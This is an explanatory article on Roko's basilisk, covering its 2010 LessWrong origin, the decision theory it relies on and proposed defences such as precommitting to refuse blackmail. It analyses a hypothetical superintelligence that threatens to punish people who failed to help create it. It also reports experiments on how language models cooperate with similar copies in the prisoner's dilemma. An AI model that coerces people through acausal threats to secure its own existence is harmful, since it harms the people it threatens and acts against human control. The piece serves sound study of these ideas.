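# Roko's Basilisk and Its Proposed Solutions: Precommitment, Rival AIs and Protective AIs

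## Roko's 2010 argument and the decision theory behind it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a hypothetical superintelligent AI (the punisher) that would punish people who had known it might exist and had not helped to create it. A user called Roko proposed it on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded a year earlier. If Roko's argument is sound, just understanding it puts a person in danger. The name came later, from the legendary serpent that kills with a glance and from David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", about images that destroy the minds of people who look at them.

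The AI would punish people only after it existed, when punishment could no longer make anyone help sooner. Roko thought that a family of decision theories then under discussion on LessWrong could solve this problem, and the thought experiment makes little sense without them.

### What Roko posted

Roko was then an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a wiki openly hostile to LessWrong. The institute aimed for a "Friendly" AI, a superintelligence that people could trust to pursue good ends without supervision. To specify those ends, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which the AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. This leaves room for moral views to improve. Yudkowsky has since said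 that CEV was obsolete as of 2004, but people around the institute were still discussing it as the plan in 2010.

On 22 July Roko published a post about the "altruist's burden", the strain on donors who feel they should give everything to the institute's cause but feel guilty towards their families when they do. The next day's post was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". LessWrong deleted that post within hours, so scholars cite a copy at RationalWiki, as Beth Singler does in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), an article on singularity thought experiments as implicit religion.

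In the argument's central passage, quoted on LessWrong's wiki, Roko wrote that if the arrival of superintelligence goes well, the resulting AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and who gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The AI's motive would be benevolent, because donors who foresaw the punishment would give more and make a good outcome more likely. RationalWiki's article gives the utilitarian reasoning. More than 150,000 people die every day, so a Friendly AI that could have saved them has reason to want its own creation brought forward. Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust, but said it was exactly the sort of injustice a utilitarian would accept.

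In Roko's version, the AI would punish only some of the existing donors, "say, the least generous half", while people who ignored existential risk altogether would enjoy the good future. Donors who took the possibility of punishment seriously were better targets, because the threat could influence what they did. Later retellings usually have the AI punishing anyone who failed to help.

Roko was not the first to think along these lines. In February 2010, Stuart Armstrong posted a scenario in which an AI locked in a box threatens to torture simulated copies of its keeper. In March, he posted again, presenting acausal blackmail as a consequence of Yudkowsky's decision theory. *Roko's basilisk* reports that by July people inside the institute were already discussing something close to the basilisk, and that Roko mentioned one of them had had terrible nightmares about it.

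### An objection to a design, with an escape for donors

Roko argued that if an AI built on CEV would torture its own supporters for not giving, nobody should build one. Many readers have misread his post as an appeal for donations backed by a threat of torture. In the comments, Roko asked for the plan to change from CEV to "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". When another user objected that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than bring donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

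Roko also offered individual donors a way out, which he called the "quantum billionaire trick". It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. *Roko's basilisk* describes a donor who buys a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to give all winnings to AI research. In some branch, a version of the donor wins and donates the money, which counts as keeping the donor's side of the bargain with the future AI. When asked whether he was actually doing this, Roko answered "sure". The article mentions that the scheme also involved bargains with unfriendly AIs in other branches, but doesn't explain them. Its summary is hostile, so it is not the best guide to the details.

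On that description, the trick looks weak even if the physics is right. Lotteries pay out less than they take in, so the ticket buyer, averaged over all the branches, gives less to AI research than someone who donates the price of the ticket. The trick could only satisfy an AI that cared whether some version of the donor had given a fortune and ignored how rare that version was. It is hard to see why an AI trying to raise as much money as possible would reason that way.

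### The prisoner's dilemma, and the same game against a copy

Roko's argument needs a theory of rational choice on which an agent can have reason to act because of a decision that lies in the future, or that has no physical influence on the agent at all. The usual way into such theories is the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players who each choose, without consulting the other, to cooperate or to defect. LessWrong uses these payoffs:

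| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | $10 each | First gets $0, second gets $15 |
| **First player defects** | First gets $15, second gets $0 | $1 each |

The first player does better by defecting whatever the second does, getting $15 instead of $10 if the second cooperates and $1 instead of $0 if the second defects. The second player can reason the same way, so both defect and get $1 each, although both could have had $10. Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, describes the version with prison sentences that gives the game its name. Two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both betray. If only one betrays, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years.

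Now let the second player be an exact copy of the first, with the same reasoning and the same information. The two will make the same choice, so half of the table can never occur:

| What both copies do | Each copy gets |
|---|---|
| Cooperate | $10 |
| Defect | $1 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), which LessWrong describes as the most popular theory among working decision theorists, an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. A CDT agent still defects here. Its choice does not cause its copy's choice, so it treats the copy's choice as a fixed unknown. If it thinks the copy will cooperate with probability x, cooperating is worth 10x dollars and defecting is worth 15x + (1 − x), or 1 + 14x, which is larger for every value of x. Two copies of a CDT agent therefore get $1 each.

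Logical decision theories give a different answer. An agent following one of them chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Both copies run the same procedure and so give the same output, which means the agent should choose the output that yields $10 instead of $1. Yudkowsky proposed the first of these theories, timeless decision theory (TDT). The cryptographer Wei Dai followed with updateless decision theory (UDT). In its standard form, UDT picks the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe, instead of the best single action. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later statement of the same basic idea. None of this work was finished in 2010. Yudkowsky withheld the formal algorithm from his long paper on TDT, and UDT has never had a complete formalization.

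The result depends heavily on how alike the players are. Suppose the other player is only a rough copy, whose choice matches the first player's with probability q. A logical decision theorist then values cooperating at 10q and defecting at q + 15(1 − q), which is 15 − 14q. Cooperating has the higher value only when q is above 0.625. A vague resemblance between two minds is therefore not enough, and neither player can count on a match without knowing a good deal about how the other reasons.

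### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960, is closer to Roko's scenario than the copy game is, because the two choices happen at different times. A highly reliable predictor sets out a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. It puts $1 million in the opaque box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and nothing if it predicts that the player will take both. The player chooses after the predictor has done this.

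| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the player can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more whether or not it holds the money. The logical theories recommend taking only the opaque box. The predictor decided whether to fill it by working out what the player's decision procedure would output, so that output determines both the contents and the choice. If the predictor is right with probability q, then on this view taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000. Taking one box is better once q exceeds 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is therefore enough, provided that its advantage comes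 from modelling how the player decides. A correlation with the player's age or nationality would not count, since the player's decision procedure doesn't affect those.

Supporters of the logical theories point out that players who take one box end up much richer than players who take both. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor has chosen to pay people for being irrational, and that a player already facing the boxes can only lose by leaving $1,000 behind. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Readers who side with CDT can stop worrying about the basilisk, because the punisher's threat does not work on their view, but the argument continues for everyone else.

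### From cooperation to blackmail

Acausal reasoning means choosing based on what a decision implies about agents who reason about it, even when the decision cannot physically affect them. Taking one box because of what a predictor has concluded about one's decision is an example. Roko's argument uses three further ideas that build on acausal reasoning.

Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later action, even if that action will then seem against one's interests. A person might do this by signing a contract with a heavy penalty for backing out, and an AI might do it by rewriting its own code. An agent that follows a logical decision theory may not need to bind itself this way, because it already acts on the policy it would have wanted others to predict.

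Acausal trade is mutually beneficial cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other. In the simplest case, two copies of the same agent cooperate from separate rooms. The LessWrong article *acausal trade* argues that neither side can exploit a good enough predictor by cheating after it has committed, because the predictor would have foreseen the cheating and never cooperated. The article adds that the parties must be close enough in power for the weaker one to have something worth offering.

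Acausal blackmail is a threat that works only because the target predicts what the threatener will do, without any message or other causal contact between them. Unlike a trade, which benefits both parties, it leaves the target worse off than if the threatener had never adopted its policy or the target had never thought about it.

LessWrong illustrates the step from trade to blackmail with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, and each knows the other's source code. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice can read this rule before Bob exists. If she is certain that he will exist one day, she seems to have a reason to leave the money, even though Bob has never communicated with her.

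Whether Alice leaves the money depends on how Bob makes decisions. If he follows CDT, he won't punish her for keeping it, because by the time he exists her choice is already made and punishing her would waste resources. Alice sees this in his code and keeps her money. If he follows TDT or UDT, he can take into account that Alice, in predicting what he will do, has in effect run a copy of his decision procedure in her head. If he is the kind of agent that punishes, the copy punishes too, so Alice leaves him the money. The same reasoning applies to the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma, except that here only Bob benefits.

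Roko's argument puts the future AI in Bob's place and the donor of 2010 in Alice's. The analogy explains why he thought the AI would single out people who had heard of the idea, since only they had any chance of modelling its reasoning. It assumes a lot, above all that a human can know a superintelligence as exactly as Alice knows Bob. It also leaves open whether Alice, who may follow a logical decision theory herself, should pay.

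### The ban and its effects

Yudkowsky replied angrily within hours. He called Roko an idiot, told him not to think about superintelligences that might blackmail him in enough detail to give them a motive, and deleted the post and all the comments under it. According to a notice left in its place, the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". The topic stayed banned until October 2015. In protest, one user threatened to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time a post was deleted, by emailing bloggers who might stir up support for a harmful regulation, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

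In a later Reddit account, which LessWrong quotes at length, Yudkowsky wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko was right about a CEV-based AI. He had feared that some unknown variant of the idea might work, and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. His original comment partly supports this account, since he doubted that anybody knew enough to put themselves in danger. But he also warned there that the post might give superintelligences a stronger motive for blackmail, so outsiders had grounds to conclude that he took the danger seriously. He has since called the deletion a huge mistake.

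The ban failed to keep the idea quiet because it made people go looking for the post. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor wrote on RationalWiki that LessWrong's members believed in an idea too horrible to discuss. Since those members could not discuss it on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and *Slate* ran an article calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Errors have continued to circulate. In 2025 Felton attributed the remark about a colleague's nightmares to Yudkowsky, who had only quoted Roko's sentence in order to answer it.

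It is unclear how many people on LessWrong accepted the argument, but it certainly shook a few of them. *Roko's basilisk* reports that some commenters complained that merely reading the post had put them at greater risk, and that some people suffered serious distress even when they were fairly sure the problem was silly. Roko left the site and later wrote that he wished he had never come across any of these ideas. He put the probability of the harm that worried him at about 1 in 500. The LessWrong wiki states that commenters broadly rejected the argument from the start, and quotes the long-standing user Gwern, who thought only a few members took it very seriously. Both wikis take sides in the dispute, and neither gives a count. Still, LessWrong makes the fair point that the outlets which described a frightened community had no evidence for it beyond the ban, and a few badly upset readers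 are compatible with a sceptical majority. The sceptics' main objection in 2010 was that an AI that already exists has nothing to gain by spending resources to punish people for what they failed to do before it was built.

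## What must be true for the threat to work

That objection attacks one premise of Roko's argument. There are six, and the threat fails if any one of them is false:

1. A superintelligent AI of the right kind will exist.
2. It will prefer to have come into existence sooner.
3. It will be able to identify the people who knew and did not help, and to harm them.
4. It will follow through, which means carrying out the punishment after those people have refused.
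5. Those people can predict the AI well enough for its policy to affect what they do.
6. They respond to the prediction by helping.

*Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, an outsider's account on Freethought Blogs, divides the argument differently. It lists at least four premises nearly unique to LessWrong, including the belief that a copy of a person is that person. That belief matters only if the AI punishes simulated copies, so it is not in the list above.

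### A motive and the means

For the threat to work, the AI must be both intelligent and powerful enough to act against people's wishes. A commenter on *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* objected that building a superintelligence and giving it that power are separate steps, and would use it only as a consultant. This won't reassure anyone who expects a superintelligence to take power without permission, but the AI gaining power is still a further condition for the threat.

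The AI must also care when it came into existence. Roko's benevolent AI cares because people die every day whom it could have saved. But that motive also gives it a strong reason not to torture anyone, and Yudkowsky has denied that an AI that used torture and blackmail could count as friendly, since both go against common human values. Later versions of the argument drop the benevolence and give the AI any goal that it must exist to pursue. Such an AI may have no scruples, but it may also have little reason to hurry. If its plans run for a billion years, it would lose only one ten-millionth of that time by arriving a century late. It would mainly want to exist at all, so the threat would have to make its existence more likely.

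Finding the right people could also be difficult. The AI would have to work out, possibly decades later, who had heard of the idea, who had understood it and what each had done about it. It could search records of donations and forum posts, but most private thoughts leave no record. If the people had died by then, the AI could punish only simulated copies of them.

The probability that an AI able to punish people and inclined to consider it comes to exist is p. The running example sets p at 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Someone might reach that figure by multiplying a 10% chance of a superintelligence with power over people, a 1% chance that it would care enough about its own creation to consider punishing anyone, and a 10% chance that it could find and harm those who refused. All the numbers in the example are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

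### When a person has reason to help

Let c be the cost of helping and L the loss a person suffers if the AI punishes them. The person has reason to help if

p × (chance of punishment after refusing − chance of punishment after helping) × L > c

For example, suppose c = 10 and L = 1,000,000, in the same units of well-being. If the AI would certainly punish people who refused and never punish people who helped, the bracket equals 1, and the left side is 0.0001 × 1 × 1,000,000 = 100. This is ten times the well-being the person would lose by helping. On these numbers the person should help, even though the chance that such an AI will ever exist is only 1 in 10,000.

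The bracket matters as much as p. With these values, helping stops being worthwhile once the bracket falls below 0.1. The left side would fall to 5 if the AI punished only 5% of refusers and no helpers, or if it punished 60% of refusers and, through error or malice, 55% of helpers. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, a LessWrong post, argued along these lines that nobody should trust the word of a threatener that has already shown it does not have their interests at heart.

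Roko's own version, in which the AI punishes the less generous half of donors, makes the bracket smaller still. Suppose the donors are all alike and reason alike, and the AI breaks ties at random. If every donor gives 10 more, each still has a 50% chance of landing in the less generous half and being punished. A donor could gain by giving more than the others, but one who reasons acausally, as Roko invites people to do, should expect similar donors to do the same.

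### Alice and Bob

The size of the bracket depends on what the AI would do after someone refused. The case of Alice and Bob isolates that question. Alice knows Bob's source code and is certain that he will exist, so for her p is 1. Suppose paying Bob costs Alice 10 and gives him 10, while punishing her would cost him 1 and her 1,000,000.

Suppose first that Bob follows CDT. If Alice has kept the money, punishing her leaves him with −1 and doing nothing leaves him with 0, so he does nothing. He could leave instructions to announce a punishment, but she can see that he would not carry it out. The bracket is therefore 0 for Alice, so she keeps her money.

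If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he compares policies instead of acts. If his policy is to punish Alice for not paying, she foresees a loss of 1,000,000 and pays 10 to avoid it, so Bob ends up with 10. If his policy is never to punish, she keeps the money and he gets nothing. Bob prefers 10 to nothing, so he adopts the first policy. He never bears the cost of punishing Alice, because she pays.

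Bob's threat works only if Alice pays whenever his policy makes paying better for her than refusing. If she refused whatever his policy, he would get −1 for punishing her and 0 for leaving her alone. He seems to have power over her because the story fixes how she responds and lets him choose his policy around that.

Alice's decision theory matters less here than Bob's. She acts first, and her refusal would physically cause the punishment, so even under CDT she should pay once she is sure that Bob punishes refusal. The same is true of the person in the formula above. Believing that CDT is correct therefore does not protect people worried about the basilisk from an AI built on some other theory, though they are safe if the AI also follows CDT.

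### When an AI has reason to punish

For the AI, a policy of punishing is worthwhile only if

(chance of existing with the policy − chance of existing without it) × value of existing > expected cost of punishing

Suppose that existing is worth 1,000,000 to the AI, in its own units, and that punishing everyone who refused would cost it 1,000. Its chance of coming into existence is 10% if people expect no punishment. If they do expect punishment, enough of them help to raise the chance to 11%. Before anyone knows whether the AI will exist, its prospects are these:

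| | People expect punishment and help | People expect no punishment and do not help |
|---|---|---|
| **AI punishes refusers** | 11% × 999,000 = 109,890 | 10% × 999,000 = 99,900 |
| **AI never punishes** | 11% × 1,000,000 = 110,000 | 10% × 1,000,000 = 100,000 |

The payoffs have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Whatever people expect, the AI does better by not punishing. But if people foresee its conduct perfectly, the only possible results are 109,890 for punishing and 100,000 for not punishing. The extra percentage point in the AI's chance of existing adds 10,000 to its expected payoff, and carrying out the punishment subtracts only 110.

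An AI that follows CDT decides whether to punish only once it exists. Its chance of existing is then 100% whether it punishes or not, so the difference in the formula is zero, and any downside to punishing outweighs it. This holds even though a superintelligence could punish people with very little effort. With c, L and p as above, it could punish only one refuser in nine, chosen at random, and still leave the bracket slightly over 0.1.

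A CDT agent has reason to rewrite itself to carry out some threats, because agents who can bind themselves often do better when others can predict them. But by its own reasoning, the change is worthwhile only for dealings that begin afterwards. The people who refused made their choice before the AI existed, so no later change to its code can affect what they did.

The threat therefore requires an AI that reasons acausally, but acausal reasoning alone is not enough. The AI knows that it exists and when its creators finished it, so it has a reason to punish only if it follows the policy that would have looked best before its existence was certain. An agent using UDT does this, because it evaluates policies without first taking into account what it has observed. But UDT is unfinished, and whether a complete version would recommend punishing people is an open question.

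### Evidence from language models

Recent experiments give some idea of whether AI systems are likely to reason acausally. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, sampling each decision ten times. Some prompts included a score from 0% to 100% for the model's similarity to the other player. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected when the score was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%, with the full switch happening somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, then went back to defecting at higher scores. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and seldom the total for both players, so kindness probably does not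 explain the cooperation.

Researchers also question models about these problems directly. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research's test DTBench contains 407 questions with correct answers about Newcomb-like problems and 130 about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Kundu and colleagues also quote a finding from Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory (EDT). EDT recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Like the logical theories, it recommends cooperating with an exact copy and taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

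These results make it harder to assume that a future AI would follow CDT, but they are much weaker evidence that it would punish anyone. Cooperation with a similar player benefits both sides, and Kundu and colleagues did not test whether the models would accept a loss to harm someone over a choice that person had already made. An AI following EDT would normally have no reason to do so either. It already knows that it exists, so punishing people would give it no further evidence of that. More worryingly, two of the models tested, one from Google's Gemini family and one from Anthropic's Claude family, responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. An AI that reasoned this carelessly might see a connection between its own policy and people's past behaviour where none existed, and punish them for no gain.

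### Yudkowsky's obstacles

In a 2014 Reddit thread, Yudkowsky called the AI's lack of any incentive to carry out its threat the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk, but he did not treat it as decisive. Many theorists dispute that two rational agents always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and he noted that most of their arguments also cast doubt on this objection to the basilisk. He therefore put more weight on what the AI and its target would have to know about each other.

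The AI does best if people believe the threat and help, and it then punishes nobody. In the example, this outcome is worth 110,000 to the AI. Yudkowsky compared it to persuading the other player in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate and then defecting. To be confident that the AI won't do this, people must know a great deal about how it makes decisions. Even TDT supports cooperation only when both players follow it and each knows that the other does. In that case, both players want the arrangement to succeed.

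He wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to become a target of this kind of blackmail, even by trying. Two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other and a strong wish to cooperate might be able to trust each other. But a human would have no reason to try, since success would only give the AI a motive to carry out its threat.

In the example, people would need less knowledge than Yudkowsky's wording suggests. The AI loses so little by punishing that the policy benefits it if people are just over one percentage point more likely to help an AI that will punish than one that won't. But that difference has to depend on what the AI actually does. Someone who read about the basilisk on a blog in 2010 would have read the same post, and felt the same fear, whether or not an AI eventually punished anyone. If people's expectations have no connection with what the AI does,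 the policy cannot raise its chance of existing, and UDT gives it no more reason to punish than CDT does.

Making the threatened punishment worse can further weaken the AI's motive to carry it out. With L at 1,000,000 and c at 10, a person should help whenever refusing adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the probability of punishment. They could refuse a harmless AI only if they were more than 99.999% confident that it was harmless, and nobody can be that sure about an AI that hasn't been built. Someone frightened enough to act on so small a chance will help the AI whether or not it would really punish them, so it has no reason to carry out the punishment.

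A defender of Roko's argument can reply that a human only needs to model the part of a superintelligence that decides whether to punish. That part may follow the same short argument as the human, that an AI that punishes is more likely to exist and so it should punish. If both follow this argument, their conclusions are connected. This is probably the best answer to Yudkowsky, but there is an equally short argument for letting people believe the threat and never carrying it out. A human can follow both arguments and still not know which one the AI would act on.

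Some philosophers would reject an earlier step in the defender's reply. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT's answer, which is to defect, in a prisoner's dilemma where neither player knows much about how the other decides. A person trying to guess how a future superintelligence decides is in much the same position. Supporters of the logical theories could also accept defection in that case, because their argument for cooperating requires evidence that the players reason alike.

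Yudkowsky added that he knew of other obstacles but was withholding them in case his reasoning had a flaw that somebody could repair. Readers cannot assess arguments he has not published, so these add little to his case.

### Whether people would help

Even people who were sure of the punishment might oppose the AI, as Roko did, instead of helping to build it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* notes that websites that present his argument as a fundraising tactic never cite anyone who used it that way.

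Opposition would leave the AI worse off than if it had made no threat. Suppose the prospect of punishment leads people to campaign against the AI, which lowers its chance of existing from 10% to 9%. A policy of punishing is then worth 9% × 999,000 = 89,910 to the AI, compared with 100,000 for never punishing. Punishing is the worse policy even if the AI follows UDT and people predict it perfectly.

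The threat also depends on how many people it could influence. According to *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, believing in the threat means accepting about five very specific ideas. The people who accept them all may be too few to affect whether or when anyone builds a superintelligence. If they could raise the AI's chance of existing only from 10% to 10.005%, a policy of punishing them would be worth about 99,950 to the AI, which is less than leaving them alone would be worth.

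## Precommitting to refuse blackmail

People can make the last of these conditions false by being the kind of people who will not help, however bad the threat. An AI that predicts their refusal has nothing to gain from a policy of punishing them, so refusing could prevent the punishment. LessWrong's wiki suggests that the best general response to blackmail is a credible precommitment never to give in, even when giving in would be less harmful at the time.

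### Commitment in ordinary bargaining

In 1956 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain from an irreversible commitment, because the other side then has to adapt to it. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), a short game theory paper, the idea that players can do better by making their actions depend on what their opponents do goes back at least to Schelling. He discussed commitment as a way of making threats, but potential victims can use it too. If a shop keeps its takings in a safe that the staff cannot open, robbers who know this gain nothing by threatening the staff. The staff are in more danger if a robber comes who doesn't know about the safe, since they cannot hand over the money. The shop accepts that risk because far fewer robbers will come.

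The shop can put up a sign about its safe, but someone facing acausal blackmail cannot send the threatener a message. They don't need to if the threatener can predict them. Their protection comes from what they would actually do, so vowing to refuse while secretly planning to give in would not help.

If Alice and Bob each settle on a policy, their gains and losses are these:

| | Alice pays | Alice refuses |
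|---|---|---|
| **Bob punishes refusal** | Bob +10, Alice −10 | Bob −1, Alice −1,000,000 |
| **Bob never punishes** | Bob +10, Alice −10 | Bob 0, Alice 0 |

Two of the four results are stable, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own policy. In one, Bob punishes refusal and Alice pays, and in the other, Bob never punishes and Alice refuses. Alice prefers the second, and she can bring it about if Bob has to choose his policy in response to hers. If Bob commits first, he may get the result he wants instead.

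### Mechanical blackmail

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use an example called mechanical blackmail to show how FDT leads an agent to refuse blackmail without a separate commitment. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target, and she has written a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the target can stop it, by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the target perfectly and runs the program only if she expects the target to pay on receiving her letter.

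Once the letter arrives, a CDT agent takes it as given that the program is running. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so the agent pays. The blackmailer ran the program because she predicted this. An EDT agent pays for much the same reason. Both agents would have been better off if they were known to refuse blackmail, and both would have paid beforehand for a way to commit themselves to refusing.

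An FDT agent asks what its decision procedure should output when a letter arrives. The blackmailer worked out that same output before deciding whether to run the program, so the agent compares two possibilities:

- If the output is to pay, the blackmailer foresees it and sends the letter, and the agent loses $1,000.
- If the output is to refuse, the blackmailer foresees it and sends nothing, and the agent loses nothing.

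The agent therefore refuses even after receiving the letter. It uses the letter to identify which situation its decision procedure must respond to, but it doesn't treat the blackmailer's prediction as fixed, because that prediction depended on the answer the agent is now working out. When it imagines refusing, it imagines a world in which no letter came. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, an agent that would refuse never receives a letter, so it loses nothing by planning to refuse.

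Real predictors make mistakes, and then a refuser will sometimes receive a letter and lose $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, still less than the $1,000 that a payer always loses. Other error rates give these results:

| Chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment | Average loss from refusing | Loss from paying | Better policy |
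|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Equally good |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Pay |

The paper gives 0.011% as an error rate at which an FDT agent pays. At that rate, refusing would cost only $110 on average, so the figure should probably be 0.11%.

FDT therefore recommends refusing a threat only when the error rate is lower than the demand divided by the harm, which here is 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.1%. In the running example, helping means a loss of c = 10, and the harm, weighted by the probability that a punisher exists, is p × L = 100. The error rate must therefore be below 10% for refusing to be the better policy. This limit falls as the threatened harm grows. If L were a billion instead of a million, it would be 0.01%.

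The basilisk would also be harder to deter than Mechanical blackmail suggests. The blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so she needs to be about 99.9% sure of payment before she runs the program. Bob risks only 1 to gain 10, so threatening Alice is worthwhile if he sees more than a 1 in 11 chance that she will pay. An even smaller chance of compliance would be enough for a superintelligence that loses almost nothing by punishing people. If it sets a single policy for everybody, a small minority who give in could make punishment worthwhile, and the people who refused would suffer as a result. Refusing protects an individual only if the AI considers people one at a time, or if nearly everyone refuses.

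### Retro-blackmail

A CDT agent that foresees blackmail can try to rewrite itself to refuse. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) show that this often fails to protect it.

In one example, an AI has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher obtains its source code, which lets him predict it perfectly. He has a computer virus that would cost him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once he deploys it, the AI can stop it only by paying him $100 million within a day. He is cautious, so he will deploy it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. If the AI follows CDT, it pays, for the same reason as in mechanical blackmail. But if it can rewrite itself before the researcher takes its code, it should make itself an agent that refuses, because this would cause him to read that agent's code and decide not to deploy the virus.

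In retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the AI's original code when the AI gets an opportunity to rewrite itself. He knows about this opportunity, and before deciding whether to deploy the virus, he works out from the original code whether the AI will use it. If the AI will rewrite itself to refuse, he does nothing.

The AI ought to rewrite itself, but CDT advises against it. The researcher's prediction depends on a copy of the original code, and nothing the AI does now has any causal effect on what that copy does. The AI can therefore reason through both cases:

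- If the copy would rewrite itself, the researcher will not deploy the virus anyway, so rewriting gains nothing.
- If the copy would not rewrite itself, the virus is coming. An AI that has rewritten itself will refuse and lose $150 million, when it could have paid $100 million.

By this reasoning, rewriting its code never helps the AI and may cost it $50 million, so it leaves the code alone. The copy reasons the same way, and the researcher sees this and deploys the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an AI certain that its copy would not rewrite itself should be willing to pay $49 million to avoid the change that would have protected it.

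An agent following a logical decision theory recognises that it and the copy are running the same procedure. If it decides to rewrite itself, so does the copy, and the researcher finds nobody to blackmail. Refusing can remain the better policy with much less accurate predictions than in mechanical blackmail, because the demand is two-thirds of the harm. If the damage is exactly $150 million, refusing is better as long as the researcher wrongly expects payment from fewer than two in three refusers.

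Choosing policies instead of single acts, as UDT does, is not enough to prevent retro-blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent that chooses policies refuses to pay in the original virus case but still pays in retro-blackmail, because it treats the copy as independent. To account for its connection with the copy, an agent needs a theory of "logical counterfactuals", or what would follow if a mathematical fact, such as the output of a particular program, were different. Soares and Fallenstein say that no satisfactory theory exists.

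Retro-blackmail matters for the basilisk because a future AI might reconstruct from old records how people reasoned before they thought of committing themselves. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humans hardly face this problem because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough before they commit themselves for it to matter. That is reasonable for now, but a superintelligence with decades of data may predict them better.

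The basilisk also differs from both blackmail cases in the order of events. The researcher predicts first and then acts, whereas the punisher comes into existence after people have helped or refused and may be able to look up what they did. Even an AI that follows UDT would choose its policy based on how people could have been expected to respond, so a refusal can deter it only by affecting that expectation.

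### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

Philosophers have objected that FDT gives terrible advice to someone who already has the letter. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Another journal later published a presentation of the theory, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). Schwarz imagines a person who has done something that would ruin them if it became public, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably but not infallibly, and the person is certain never to be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but this person has already received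 the threat, so, as Schwarz writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

Schwarz's example is a problem for FDT only if the blackmailer very rarely threatens people who would refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. With an error rate of 1 in 100,000, a policy of refusing would cost $10 on average, so FDT would recommend paying. But Schwarz can stipulate a more accurate blackmailer, and at some point FDT will recommend accepting ruin to save a dollar.

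William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a more extreme example, called Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A person must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago put a bomb in the Left box if she predicted that the person would take Right, and nothing if she predicted Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The person finds a note saying that she predicted Right and put a bomb in Left. They are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

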